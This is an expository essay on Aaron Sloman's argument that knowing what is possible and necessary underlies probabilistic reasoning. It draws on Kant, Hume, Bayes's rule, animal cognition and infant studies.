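# Aaron Sloman on possibilities rather than probabilities in understanding the world

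## Who Aaron Sloman is, and what "possible", "necessary" and "probable" mean

Aaron Sloman (born 1936) is a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher. He argues that people, some other animals and future robots understand the world mainly by grasping what can, cannot and must happen, and only secondarily by estimating what is likely. His view conflicts with AI that learns only statistical regularities, and with two accounts of the mind that rest on probability: Bayesian models, in which a mind revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, and predictive processing, in which the brain mainly predicts its sensory input and corrects the errors.

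Sloman (2016), in *Natural Vision and Mathematics*, describes someone who starts putting a sweater on a small child by pushing the child's hand into the cuff of a sleeve. Anyone who thinks about the shape of a sweater can see that this will never end with the child wearing it properly. A learner that has only kept a tally of failed attempts has good reason to expect another failure. But the tally doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will fail, so in Sloman's view the learner does not yet know that success is impossible. The dispute is about what someone who reasons about the sweater's shape has that this learner lacks, and whether more counting could ever supply it.

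### Career

Sloman came to these questions from mathematics. He grew up in southern Africa, took a degree in mathematics and physics at the University of Cape Town in 1956 and went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. Around 1958, as a mathematics graduate student who mixed with philosophers, he got the impression that Immanuel Kant had come closest to describing Sloman's experience of doing mathematics. Most of those philosophers thought modern physics had refuted Kant.

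He changed subject and wrote a doctoral thesis, *Knowing and understanding* (1962), in defence of Kant. Its stated aim was to show that there are "synthetic necessary truths", which could not have been false but are not true by definition. In the abstract, he admits that this was "really a pretext" for a broader inquiry into how the meanings of words help determine whether a statement is true, and when understanding a statement is enough to know that it is true. He deliberately used simple examples, such as "Every three-sided figure is three-angled".

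After two years teaching philosophy at Hull, Sloman moved to the University of Sussex in 1964. Max Clowes, a computer vision researcher, introduced him to AI and programming around 1969. Sloman writes that purely philosophical debates about mathematics are hard to resolve, and that programming offered a different kind of test, which was to show how a "baby robot" could grow up to be a mathematician in the way Kant's account requires. In 2016 he wrote that this had not yet been achieved. The plan also put him at odds with a leading proposal in AI at the time, by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, that an intelligent machine could use sentences in formal logic as its main form of representation. In a 1971 paper Sloman replied that logic would not be enough, since mathematicians such as Euclid and Archimedes had reasoned with diagrams. He later criticized statistical AI as well, and has kept up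 both criticisms.

Sloman (1978) extended the idea to science as a whole in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*. He argued that the deepest scientific work explains what kinds of thing are possible and how they are possible, and that discovering laws and correlations is shallower. In their reviews, the philosopher Stephen Stich and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both criticised that chapter. They objected to Sloman's claim that an explanation of a possibility can belong to the core of science even if nobody could falsify it. Their objection is understandable, because no number of observations in which something fails to happen can refute a theory that it is merely possible.

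In 1991 Sloman took a research chair at Birmingham. The University of Birmingham lists him as an honorary professor of AI and cognitive science who retired in 2002 and is "still doing full time research". Since about 2011 he has worked mostly on what he calls the Meta-Morphogenesis project. The name comes from Alan Turing's work on morphogenesis, in which Turing asked how small chemical interactions could turn a fertilised egg into an animal or plant. In *Meta-Morphogenesis*, Sloman (2012) similarly asks how, across whole lineages, changing environments, changing bodies and previously evolved information processing might together have produced more complex ways of controlling behaviour. The prefix "meta" fits because evolution also altered the mechanisms that produce later changes.

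One of his favourite examples in this project is the Portia spider, which can study a scene for about 20 minutes and then climb a branching route to a point above its prey, even though it repeatedly loses sight of the prey on the way. The spider seems to need some stored record of the route. Sloman thinks abilities like this are distant forerunners of Euclid's, though he says this link is conjecture.

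### Possible, impossible, necessary and contingent

Philosophers call these four words modal terms. Something is possible if it can exist or occur, and impossible if it cannot. It is necessary if it must be so, meaning that its opposite is impossible. It is contingent if it is so but could have been otherwise. For instance, it is contingent that a door is open if somebody could have shut it.

Sloman (2008), in *A New Approach to Philosophy of Mathematics*, adapts an example from Kant. A child who walks along a row of houses passes them in a certain order, and on the way back passes them in reverse order. At first the child finds that this happens, and later the child can come to see that it must happen. The colours of the houses are contingent, so the child can learn them only by looking. Sloman uses the term "toddler theorem" for a fact that a young child first learns by trial and can later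 see must be so. His other examples are that you cannot get your feet into your slippers by sliding them around on the floor, and that moving towards an open door makes more information available about the room beyond.

The slipper example shows that such statements leave a lot out. Putting the slipper on is presumably impossible because a foot that never leaves the floor cannot get on top of the sole. It would be possible if the slipper had no sole, or if the wearer could lift a heel. So "impossible" here means impossible under certain conditions, and part of understanding the fact is knowing which conditions matter.

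Sloman uses "must" in what philosophers call the alethic sense, from the Greek word for truth, which concerns how things can and cannot be. In everyday speech, people also use "must" to state a duty, as in "you must pay the fine", or to make a guess from evidence, as in "you must be tired".

Two further distinctions matter for his argument. First, something may be possible even if it never happens. A straight piece of wire that lies in a drawer until it rusts away could have become a hook. Second, something may be impossible even if someone can describe it without any obvious contradiction. A story in which a magician pulls two solid linked rings apart without breaking either makes sense, and audiences think they see it happen. Yet Sloman, in *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* (2017), counts it among the impossibilities that children seem to understand without any mathematical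 training. Another is getting a shoelace out of its holes twice as fast by pulling both ends at once. From here on, "real possibility" means something that can exist or occur in the world, whether or not it ever does.

Philosophers often explain these terms through possible worlds, which are complete alternative ways for everything to be. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one world and necessary if it is true in all of them. Sloman thinks this cannot be what a child or a crow has in mind, because neither can think about the whole of this world, let alone a set of others. He thinks the child grasps how a small portion of the world could be rearranged, and which combinations of properties and relationships the rearranging allows. He proposed this in 1962, and he finds a similar view in the recent work of the philosopher Barbara Vetter. The proposal is plausible as psychology,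 but it is less clear that it competes with possible-worlds theories, since many philosophers use those theories to state when a claim about possibility or necessity is true and have no view about how toddlers think.

### Kant against Hume on mathematical knowledge

The argument that Sloman took up in his thesis goes back at least to David Hume's *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding* (1748), which divided everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Geometry and arithmetic deal with relations of ideas. A person can discover by thought alone that three times five equals half of thirty, and this would be true even if the world contained no objects to count. Matters of fact are different, because "the contrary of every matter of fact is still possible". Hume added that even a perfect regularity in the past does not by itself prove that the regularity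 will continue.

Kant replied in the *Prolegomena to any future Metaphysics* (1783) that this division was too coarse. He called a judgment analytic if it only spells out what a concept already contains. "All bodies are extended" is analytic because taking up space is part of the idea of a body. A judgment is synthetic if it adds something to the concept, as "all bodies have weight" does. Most synthetic judgments rest on experience, but Kant argued that mathematical judgments are synthetic and do not. His example was 7 + 5 = 12. The idea of adding seven and five includes uniting them in a single number, but not which number that is. To find out, a person has to go beyond the concepts and count on from seven, using five fingers or five dots. The result still does not rest on experience as a fact about weight does, because it has a necessity "which cannot be obtained from experience". Kant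 thought Hume was wrong to treat mathematics as if it depended only on avoiding contradiction.

Kant had an explanation of how particular things, such as fingers or a drawn figure, can support a truth about all cases. Lisa Shabel describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Philosophy of Mathematics*. A geometer who draws one triangle uses only what belongs to it as a triangle, so the proof doesn't depend on the lengths of its sides or the sizes of its angles. Some scholars think Kant held only the axioms to be synthetic and left the rest to logic, while others think he took the steps of the proof to depend on the figure as well. Sloman's interest in diagrams fits the second reading better.

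Sloman calls Kant "basically right" and restates Kant's view as the claim that many mathematical discoveries have three properties. They are non-analytic, meaning that logic and definitions alone do not prove them. They are non-empirical, meaning that experience may prompt them but they do not rest on it, and no experiment could refute a properly proved one. They are also necessary, meaning that there can be no counterexamples. Mathematicians can still make mistakes, and Sloman cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who showed that even great mathematicians do so when they explore something new.

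The usual objection comes from physics. Kant took Euclid's geometry as a prime example of this sort of knowledge, but Einstein's theory and the eclipse observations of 1919 indicated that physical space is not Euclidean. Sloman answers that this shows only that some of Kant's examples were wrong. Without Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, a large body of geometry remains, and mathematicians can extend it in different ways to get Euclidean or non-Euclidean geometries. That fact is a necessary truth, and nobody learned it by measuring anything. The reply works, but it gives up Kant's belief that reflection alone could tell us which geometry fits the space we live in.

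A harder objection comes from logic. In 1884 Gottlob Frege argued that arithmetic follows from logic, which would make it analytic after all, although he did not think the same of geometry. David Hilbert later gave Euclid's geometry a set of formal axioms. Sloman replies that modelling a piece of mathematics in logic does not reproduce the original discovery, since the ancient mathematicians had no modern logic. That is true, but it concerns how people found these truths, and a theorem that somebody first saw in a diagram might still follow from definitions.

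Hume and Kant agreed that experience cannot show that something must be so, and the point about the tally of failed sweaters is as much Hume's as Kant's. Sloman's case against statistics therefore does not depend on Kant's further claim that mathematics is synthetic. He needs that claim mainly for his other argument, against those who think logic and definitions would be enough for a mathematical robot.

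### Probability and Bayes's rule

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that people use in two ways. One is as a frequency, which measures how often something happens. If 200 of every 1,000 bolts on old machines of some type are stuck, the probability that one of these bolts is stuck is 0.2. People also use probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone should expect something in a single case. A mechanic may give 0.2 to the hypothesis that one particular bolt is stuck, even though that bolt either is stuck or is not. The frequency is a sensible guide to the degree of belief, but only degrees of belief apply naturally to one-off questions.

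Bayesian models use degrees of belief. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out in its entry on them, the learner begins with a set of hypotheses and gives each a prior probability, P(h). For each hypothesis there is also a likelihood, P(d | h), the probability of seeing the data d if h were true. Bayes's rule then gives the new, or posterior, probability:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the set]

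Suppose the mechanic pulls on the bolt and it does not move. A stuck bolt fails to move with probability 0.9, since a hard pull sometimes frees one. A bolt that is not stuck fails to move with probability 0.3, perhaps because the spanner slips.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of no movement | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 ÷ 0.42, about 0.43 |
| Not stuck | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 ÷ 0.42, about 0.57 |

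One failure has more than doubled the probability that the bolt is stuck, but the mechanic should still think it slightly more likely that the bolt is not stuck. If the same likelihoods apply to each new attempt, a second failure raises the probability to about 0.69 and a third to about 0.87. Further failures bring it closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

The figure of 0.42 is the sum over two hypotheses, neither of which allows for a left-handed thread, which would mean that the mechanic has been tightening the bolt all along. Bayes's rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses it starts with, so applying it each time the bolt fails to move will never add a new one. Someone has to know, or work out, that bolts can have left-handed threads. Sloman remarks that theorems about probabilities are themselves necessary truths, and Bayes's rule is one of these theorems.

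Psychologists first applied Bayesian models to human judgment in the 1950s, but lost enthusiasm after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that people's explicit estimates of probability depart systematically from the theory. Psychologists returned to the models in the late 1980s, when Roger Shepard and then John Anderson used them to work out the best possible solutions to problems such as generalising from examples, and found that these often matched what people do. Since 2000, better computing methods have let researchers extend the approach to word learning, causal reasoning and intuitive physics, using hypotheses as complex as a grammar or a network of causes.

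## The argument that knowing what is possible comes before knowing what is probable

The mechanic could not give a left-handed thread any probability before the idea of one came up. Sloman thinks a person must always be able to think of something as possible before they can know how probable it is. He laid the groundwork for this argument in chapter 2 of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), where he tried to work out what scientists aim to do.

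### The aims of science

Sloman separates learning about the form of the world from learning about its contents. The form is what kinds of thing can and cannot exist, and why. The contents are the particular things that exist at particular times and places. A chemist who breaks down a sample of water usually cares about the sample only because it shows that water can be broken down, and so is not an element.

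He then divides the study of form into seven aims, most of which depend on earlier ones. Scientists need concepts and notations that let them think about new kinds of thing. They also need to find out which of these things can really exist or occur, and to explain how they are possible. For instance, the theory that matter consists of atoms that can recombine explains how chemical change is possible. The fourth aim is to find the limits on what can go together, which people usually call laws of nature. A law that all X's are Y's means that nothing can be an X without being a Y. Finding correlations, such as "in conditions C, 90% of all X's are Y's", is a separate aim, and it is the one that involves probability. The last two aims are to explain the laws and correlations, and to get rid of inadequate concepts and beliefs.

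Sloman allows that correlations can be useful, and that they may be important facts about a particular society or region. But outside quantum physics he regards the search for them as mostly a stopgap until someone finds the underlying limits. This seems too harsh. Sloman lists the theory of genes among the great explanations of possibilities, because it explains how children can inherit some of a parent's characteristics and not others. Yet Gregor Mendel arrived at the basic idea by counting peas and noticing ratios close to three to one, so frequencies were his evidence for the mechanism.

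His account of causes has a similar weakness. He says "X causes Y" means roughly that X makes it impossible for Y not to occur. Smoking causes lung cancer, but most smokers never get it. Sloman could say that smoking makes cancer unavoidable when combined with other conditions, but nobody can list those conditions, so for now doctors have to work with probabilities.

### What is conceivable and what is really possible

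People can describe a lump of wood spontaneously turning into gold, but that doesn't mean wood can do this. Sloman calls something conceivable if a person can represent it consistently in a language or other system of symbols, which may include diagrams. Feeling that one has imagined it is not enough. The question "Does the table exist more slowly than the chair?" is grammatical but has no answer, because existing is not a process with a speed.

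We can find out whether something is conceivable by analysing the words or diagrams that describe it, but finding out whether it is really possible takes some investigation of the world. Nobody could discover whether an element with atomic number 325 can exist just by thinking about what "atomic number" means. Some things are also really possible even though people cannot yet conceive of them. Sloman's examples include diffraction and the curvature of space-time, which scientists could have encountered without recognising because they lacked the concepts.

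A single real example proves that something is possible, and no later observation can undo that proof, whereas a new case can always refute a law. Sloman uses this contrast to explain how science can make lasting progress even though scientists keep replacing their laws. However, people can be wrong about whether they have a real example. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories could not repeat the result.

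Many possibilities have no examples. Sloman is confident that someone could paint ten drugged alligators with red and yellow stripes and pile them into his bath, although presumably nobody ever will. He thinks people can only tentatively infer that such things are possible. To do so, they must be able to represent the thing consistently, using concepts that have already proved useful for describing actual things, and there must be no well-established law that rules it out. This leaves some cases undecided, such as whether a normal human being could be trained from birth to run a mile in three minutes. A more recent proposal by the philosophers Boardman and Schoonen, in *Core Imagination*, applies better to people who know no scientific laws. They argue that imagination gives knowledge of everyday possibilities as long as it stays within the constraints of core cognition, the basic expectations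 about the world that people have from early in life.

Sloman also says that a theory explains a possibility only if someone can derive a description or diagram of the thing from it, much as one can generate sentences from a grammar. For example, knowing what bonds each kind of atom can form lets someone draw a huge number of molecules, including some that no chemist has made. He adds that a theory should not allow too much, and that it loses credibility if people repeatedly look for an example of what it allows and fail to find one. This partly answers the complaint by Stich and Hofstadter that nobody could falsify such explanations. But Bayes's rule describes this kind of gradual loss of credibility, so Sloman himself seems to rely on something very like probability here.

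### The argument and the replies to it

Sloman later stated the argument more directly in a talk at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probability is always the probability of something, and whoever uses it must already represent that thing as possible.
2. People can think about possibilities without giving them any probabilities.
3. So the ability to represent possibilities is more basic than the ability to estimate probabilities.

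Sloman illustrates the second premise with a tornado that destroys the Tower of London. Someone who has never considered this before can picture it straight away, then think about which walls would fall first and where the visitors could shelter, without having any view about how often tornadoes hit London.

The first premise is true if "possible" means conceivable, but it is doubtful if it means really possible. A mathematician may give a probability of 0.7 to a conjecture that turns out to be false, and so could never have been true. Frequencies are different, because if 200 of 1,000 bolts are stuck, then bolts can get stuck. But the person counting the bolts may learn this from the count itself, and needs only the concept of a stuck bolt beforehand. The argument therefore shows that people must be able to think of an outcome before they can give it a probability, but not that they must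 first know the outcome to be really possible.

Subjective Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would reply to the second premise by offering the person picturing the tornado a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays out if a tornado destroys the Tower this year, and the other if the person draws the only black ball from a bag of a million. Someone who prefers the bag apparently thinks the tornado is less likely than one in a million. Varying the number of balls would narrow the figure, even though the event may never happen once, let alone often enough to have a frequency. This shows that people can form a degree of belief when they have to choose, but not that they were using one while they pictured the falling walls. Sloman's premise requires only that they were not.

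In a more practical example from the 1978 book, Sloman writes that it may be worth building a tank in case it rains, even for someone with no idea how often it rains, "provided one needed the water enough and had time and materials to spare". A Bayesian will notice that the argument depends heavily on that condition. Suppose the tank takes two days to build, and a full tank would save a hundred days of carrying water. Then building it saves time on average if the probability of rain is above 2 ÷ 100, or 0.02. The builder doesn't need to know the probability, but does need to judge that it is not tiny. If the time really is spare, so that building the tank means giving up almost nothing, the threshold falls close to zero and it is nearly enough to know that rain is possible. Most precautions do mean giving something up, however, and nobody can prepare for everything that might happen. A builder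 who knows what is possible can see what a tank would be for, but needs some sense of likelihood to choose between the tank and a lightning rod.

A Bayesian has no reason to reject any part of this argument, because every probability model starts with a set of possible outcomes, which statisticians call the sample space. The model then assigns probabilities to the outcomes or to groups of them, with a total of 1 for the whole set. The most important reply to the argument is therefore that starting with possibilities puts no limit on what probability can do afterwards.

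The set of possibilities can even be infinite. Suppose a model builds towers by starting with one block, then repeatedly either adding another block or stopping, each with probability ½. A tower of *n* blocks then has probability (½)ⁿ, and the probabilities of all possible heights add up to 1. Statisticians call this a generative model. It meets Sloman's requirement for an explanation of possibilities, since it produces endless cases from a small set of rules, and it also assigns each case a probability.

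This model will never produce an arch, because it has no rule for laying a block across a gap. A Bayesian can add such a rule, or start with a language rich enough to describe any arrangement of blocks. But someone then has to explain where that language came from, and how a child with a few blocks could find the arch among the countless other arrangements it can describe. Sloman's argument leads to these questions but does not rule out a probabilistic answer to them.

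### Possible changes in a small part of the world

Sloman's account of how people find possibilities in everyday scenes builds on the work of the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson held that animals perceive mainly to find out what they can and cannot do, and called these opportunities and obstacles affordances. For example, a cup affords lifting to an adult but not to a newborn baby. In *Architectural and Representational Requirements for Seeing Processes, Proto-affordances and Affordances*, Sloman (2008) argues that affordances are built from simpler parts he calls proto-affordances, which are the changes that a situation allows or rules out, whether or not they matter to anyone.

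Suppose someone wants to carry an armchair through a doorway that is slightly too narrow. The chair can move forward, tilt and turn, and the door frame blocks some of these movements in some positions. These possibilities and constraints are proto-affordances, and they would be the same if a flood were pushing the chair. By combining them, the person may see that the chair will go through on its side if it goes in back first and is then turned to bring the legs round the frame. This is an affordance, because the person can do it and wants to. The person may never have moved this chair or seen this door before, and so has no record of how often this method works.

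In his 2016 paper, Sloman gives a more geometrical example using "polyflaps", which are flat shapes with straight edges and a single fold. If a polyflap touches the surfaces under it at only two points, it can tip either way around the line between them. To be stable, it needs a third point of support away from that line, and a vertical line through its centre of gravity must pass inside the triangle formed by the three points. The same reasoning works if the three supports are pillars of different heights. Sloman says in a footnote that he discovered this while writing the paper, so he was not drawing on statistics about polyflaps. He worked out the three-pillar case by thinking about how the polyflap could move, although a Bayesian could answer that he had already handled plenty of wobbly objects.

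Philosophers distinguish *de re* possibility, which is about a thing ("This wire can bend"), from *de dicto* possibility, which applies to a whole statement ("It is possible that some wire bends"). Sloman (1996), in *Actual Possibilities*, suggests that the ability to use *de re* knowledge is more primitive. This fits his view, described earlier, that a child thinks about how a small part of the world could change and doesn't need complete possible worlds, which would also settle every unrelated fact.

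Others have come to views similar to Sloman's. In *From Worlds to Possibilities*, the logician Humberstone (1981) pointed out that "I might have had straight hair" describes a way things could have been different without specifying how everything else would have been. He therefore developed a modal logic based on possibilities that leave many details open, which weakens the objection that only whole worlds can make talk of possibility precise. Phillips and Kratzer come very close to Sloman's proposal in *Decomposing modal thought*, where they argue that thinking about possibility is built from simpler abilities, chiefly that of considering "possible extensions of a part of the actual world".

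Vetter, in *An Agency-Based Epistemology of Modality*, also starts with *de re* possibilities, but traces knowledge of them to acting. A person who wants tea reaches out and grasps the mug without first trying to move it by telepathy or pull it along by touching it with a finger. Vetter argues that this would be chaotic guesswork unless the person already knew something about what their body can do and what can be done with the mug. People also learn about possibilities from how action feels, for instance when they resist an urge to talk too much or when something won't budge.

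Vetter's account supports the idea that knowledge of possibilities is basic, since people need some of it before they can do anything deliberate. But she differs from Sloman on where the rest comes from. She explores the view that everything people know about possibility beyond their experience of acting comes from ordinary methods such as deduction, induction and choosing the best theory. Sloman thinks that at least the mathematical part needs more than these methods.

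### Spiders and crows

Sloman uses the Portia spider's planned detours as one of his main pieces of evidence that an animal can work out what is possible in a place it has never seen. The spider keeps losing sight of its prey, so a detour is hard to explain as a chain of fixed reactions to the prey. The detours are weaker evidence that the spider doesn't use probabilities, because a robot that planned a route over a stored map and also weighed how likely each branch was to hold might behave just like the spider.

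In 2002 Betty, a New Caledonian crow in an Oxford laboratory, became famous for bending a straight piece of wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical glass tube. Sloman adds that in the videos she makes hooks in several ways, all of which work immediately, with no visible trial and error. He concludes that she "clearly understood what was possible", because she had not lived among wire, and twigs break or spring back when bent. He had been more cautious in the slides for a 2008 talk, *Understanding the functions of animal vision*, where he left open whether she knew why her hooks worked or simply made them.

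That caution was justified, because in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild New Caledonian crows also bend twigs when they make tools. Betty may therefore have applied a habit of her species to a new material. Sloman's remark about twigs no longer shows that bending was new to her, and she is no longer a clear case of an animal that saw a wholly new possibility. But her variety of methods still needs explaining, and an inherited habit would not be learning from statistics either.

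### Infants and adults

If possibilities come before probabilities in the mind as well as in logic, small children should show some sign of it. Cesana-Arlotti, Téglás and Bonatti (2012) defend a theory of this sort in *The Probable and the Possible at 12 Months*. They draw on an experiment in which 12-month-old infants watched three yellow objects and one blue object bounce around inside a container with an opening at the bottom. A screen then hid the objects, and one came out. The infants looked longer when it was the blue one, which suggests surprise. They had never seen anything leave the container before, so they could not have been relying on how often each colour had come out.

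Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues propose that infants derive such expectations from the future possibilities they represent. Any of the four objects could come out next, and in three of the four cases it is yellow. On this account, possibilities come before probabilities, as Sloman's argument predicts. But to reach a probability of ¾, the infants must also treat the four cases as equally likely, which would be wrong if, say, the yellow objects were almost too wide for the opening. A list of possibilities does not include how likely each one is, so probability adds that information.

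The researchers accept that other theories could also explain the data. Infants might have a general sense of how samples reflect the groups they come from, or they might run a rough mental simulation of the bouncing objects. The experiment also cannot show which ability develops first, since the infants already seem to have both.

Later results give Sloman less support. Leahy and Carey, in *Modal concepts*, point out that infants and toddlers who seemed to prepare for alternative futures in earlier experiments did not have to contrast the possible with the impossible. When three-year-olds choose between a cup that must contain a reward and two that each only might, they pick the certain cup just half the time. So 12-month-olds may have a sense of what is likely and still have trouble with "must" and "might" two years later.

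Sloman has a fair answer to this. In the cup task the reward is already in place, and the child doesn't know where. Philosophers call this kind of possibility epistemic, because it depends on what someone knows. A toddler could be poor at keeping track of their own ignorance and still be good at seeing how a lid can turn. Sloman also thinks that children and animals use concepts long before they can express them. But that makes his view harder to test, because failure in a task that asks for an explicit choice would only ever be weak evidence against it.

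In *Possibilities and human reasoning*, the psychologist Johnson-Laird (2023) argues that adults reason by building mental models of possibilities. When people are told that the physicist Richard Feynman put milk or lemon or both in his tea, they think of these three cases and conclude from them that he may have put in both, although standard logic does not allow that inference. Johnson-Laird calls such possibilities "the likely source of probabilities", which people express as numbers only in cultures that use numbers in this way.

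Sloman objects to theories that base reasoning on probability because people without training are bad at combining probabilities. When asked how likely two things are to be true together, they tend to take a rough average of the separate probabilities. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and wind 0.4. The average is 0.5, but rain and wind together cannot be more likely than wind alone. Averaging in the same way for rain without wind, wind without rain, and neither gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so the four estimates add up to 2 instead of 1. This is good evidence that people do not consciously calculate with probabilities, but weaker evidence against Bayesian models of unconscious processes, such as those in vision.

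Johnson-Laird also observes that stating a probability cannot create an obligation. "The probability that you leave is 100%" doesn't oblige anyone to leave, whereas "it is necessary for you to leave" can. He takes this as a further sign that possibilities underlie probabilities. But the observation concerns permission and duty, which Sloman sets aside, and it doesn't show how people think about what can happen.

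Johnson-Laird says that people in everyday life speak of things as barely possible, highly possible or nearly certain, and that this scale resembles subjective probability and may even be identical to it. This could count against Sloman, because if it is right, someone who says "it may rain" is already making a rough estimate of how likely rain is. That is plausible for epistemic possibility, which most of Johnson-Laird's examples involve, but much less plausible for the wire in the drawer, which can bend whether or not anyone expects it to.

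## The argument that statistics cannot show what must be so

A single example shows that something is possible, but no number of failures shows that something is impossible. Sloman's second argument rests on this difference. Sloman put it briefly in his 2016 paper for the CEUR Workshop Proceedings, using the sweater that nobody can put on a child by starting at the cuff. It has two premises and a conclusion:

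1. A record in which every attempt failed does not guarantee that the next attempt will fail.
2. People sometimes know that the next attempt must fail.
3. So they have some way of reasoning that does not depend on statistics.

### What a perfect record supports

Bayes's rule makes the first premise exact. Suppose a learner has no idea how often the cuff method fails, and starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is *p*ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next attempt fails, after *n* failures:

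P(next attempt fails | *n* failures) = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The probability that the next attempt will fail is about 0.95 after 20 failures and 0.999 after 1,000. But even after 1,000 failures, the probability that the next 1,000 attempts will all fail is only 1,001 ÷ 2,001, or about one half. A learner who is almost certain that the next attempt will fail should still be quite unsure whether the method always fails.

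Part of the trouble is that a uniform prior spreads belief over infinitely many rates, which leaves nothing for the exact rate of 1. Another learner might give half of their belief to the law that the method always fails, and spread the other half evenly. After *n* failures, the probability of the law is

½ ÷ [½ + ½ × 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The same figure now applies to the law itself, so data can make someone nearly certain that something always happens, provided they already took the idea seriously.

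Even complete certainty that something will happen would not show that it must happen. For example, a wire that stayed straight until it rusted away in a drawer could have been bent into a hook. In *Can Digital Computers Support Ancient Mathematical Consciousness?*, Sloman (2018) therefore insists that necessity and impossibility are not kinds of probability.

A Bayesian could answer that "this method cannot work" is itself a hypothesis, which gains probability with each failure. That is true, and it is often a sensible way to learn what is impossible. However, the hypothesis "this method could work but never will" predicts the same failures, so those failures support both hypotheses equally. The learner needs some other reason to choose between them.

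Someone who thinks about how a sweater goes on can see why putting the child's hand in at the cuff must fail. The hand has to come out of the cuff, with the arm behind it in the sleeve. If the hand goes in at the cuff, the rest of the arm and the child are on the wrong side, and the whole child would have to be pulled through the cuff, which is too narrow. The same reasoning shows that the method would work with a cuff as wide as a barrel, because the child would fit through. A tally of failures with ordinary sweaters doesn't contain that information.

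### Blocks, fish and bowls

In another of Sloman's examples, a child tries to arrange blocks in a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. Twelve blocks can make two rows of six or three rows of four. With thirteen, the child always ends up with a gap or a leftover block.

The shorter side of the rectangle cannot be four blocks or more, because even four rows of four need 16 blocks. It cannot be two, because the total would then be even, and 13 is odd. It cannot be three, because four rows of three use 12 blocks and five use 15. No other cases remain. Thirteen different blocks can be laid out in more than six billion orders, and this argument covers all of them, so nobody needs to try any.

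Patrick Hayes told Sloman about a conference receptionist who tried to arrange uncollected name cards into a rectangle. With some numbers of cards she couldn't do it. Those numbers were prime, but she had only her failures to go on, and she wrongly blamed her own stupidity.

The other example is a fisherman who wants one fish for each member of his family. He could take everyone to the river and hand out fish until nobody is empty-handed. It is easier to ask each person for a bowl, put one fish in each and carry the bowls home. Sloman writes that someone who reasoned only from statistics would need repeated trials before trusting the bowl method, while someone who reasoned mathematically would see that both methods must give the same result.

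Each person has exactly one bowl, and each bowl holds exactly one fish. Two people could have the same fish only if they shared a bowl, and a fish could be left over only if its bowl had no owner. One-to-one correspondence is transitive, which means that if the people match the bowls and the bowls match the fish, then the people match the fish, however many people there are.

These examples make the second premise hard to deny, because it would be odd to describe someone who follows the argument about thirteen blocks as merely very confident. The examples are good evidence that people can reason without statistics. But both arguments are easy to write as formal proofs that a computer can check, so they give little support to Sloman's further claim that logic also leaves something out.

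### Toddler theorems

Sloman's toddler theorems are meant to show how knowledge of what must be so can begin with experience. For example, a child may walk past a row of houses and find that they come in reverse order on the way back. If a red house comes before a blue one on the way out, the child can later work out that the blue house lies between the red house and anyone returning from the far end, so that person must reach the blue one first. Once the child has worked this out, the number of streets the child has tried no longer matters. The reasoning does assume that the child turns round, because on a circular street one can get home by carrying on, without passing either house again.

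Sloman gives more examples in *Why (and how) did biological evolution produce mathematicians?*. Pulling on a slack string attached to a toy first straightens the string and then moves the toy. Nobody can push a drawer shut while gripping its top front edge. Eight cubes make a solid cube but not a solid square, and nine make a solid square but not a cube. He conjectures that the ability to see that such facts have no exceptions evolved because animals had to solve new problems in complicated surroundings. An animal that can work out that a plan will fail doesn't have to waste time or risk injury by trying it.

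In Sloman's most striking case, a girl of seventeen and a half months, who could not yet talk, pushed a pencil through a hole in a sheet of paper. She seemed to him to be testing the idea that if the pencil can go through the hole point first from one side, it must be possible to move it round and push it through point first from the other. Sloman does not claim that his words describe her thoughts accurately. This is one observation, and she may just have enjoyed pushing the pencil through. Even if his interpretation is right, the fact that she was testing the idea suggests that she did not yet see that it had to be true.

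Controlled experiments have had mixed results. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood cites evidence that infants of two and a half months already respond differently to possible and impossible movements of objects. But two-year-olds failed Hood's own tasks, which required them to predict outcomes that depend on solid objects not passing through each other. Being surprised by an event is evidently easier than working out beforehand that it cannot happen.

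Kibbe and Leslie (2016) describe a similar gap. Infants of seven and a half months take height into account when judging whether a container can completely hide an object. They don't do this for a tube, which is like a container without a bottom, until about 14 months. Yet an upright object that is too tall will stick out of either. If infants understood why height matters, one would expect them to consider it for both at the same age. The delay suggests that they instead learn about one kind of object at a time.

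Sloman also cites Jean Piaget's finding that children under about five or six have trouble with one-to-one matching, for instance when someone spreads out one of two matched rows. But he is rightly wary of such tests. Piaget found that children shown more apples than bananas often say there are more apples than fruit. Sloman reports that children answer correctly if they count the apples, then the fruit, and then hear the question again. Some then get similar questions right without help.

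### Why Sloman thinks logic is not enough either

A logical proof shows that something must be so if its premises are true, which Sloman argues statistics cannot do. In *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, Sloman (1971) argued that logical validity is only a special case of a wider kind of validity. He defined an inference as valid if anything that fits all the starting representations must also fit the final one, and these representations can be diagrams.

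For example, a drawing might show the men in a room as a circle inside the circle for the students, with the circle for the redheads entirely outside the students' circle. The men's circle and the redheads' circle then cannot overlap. Whether the drawing fits the room is a question of fact, but if it does, none of the men can be redheads.

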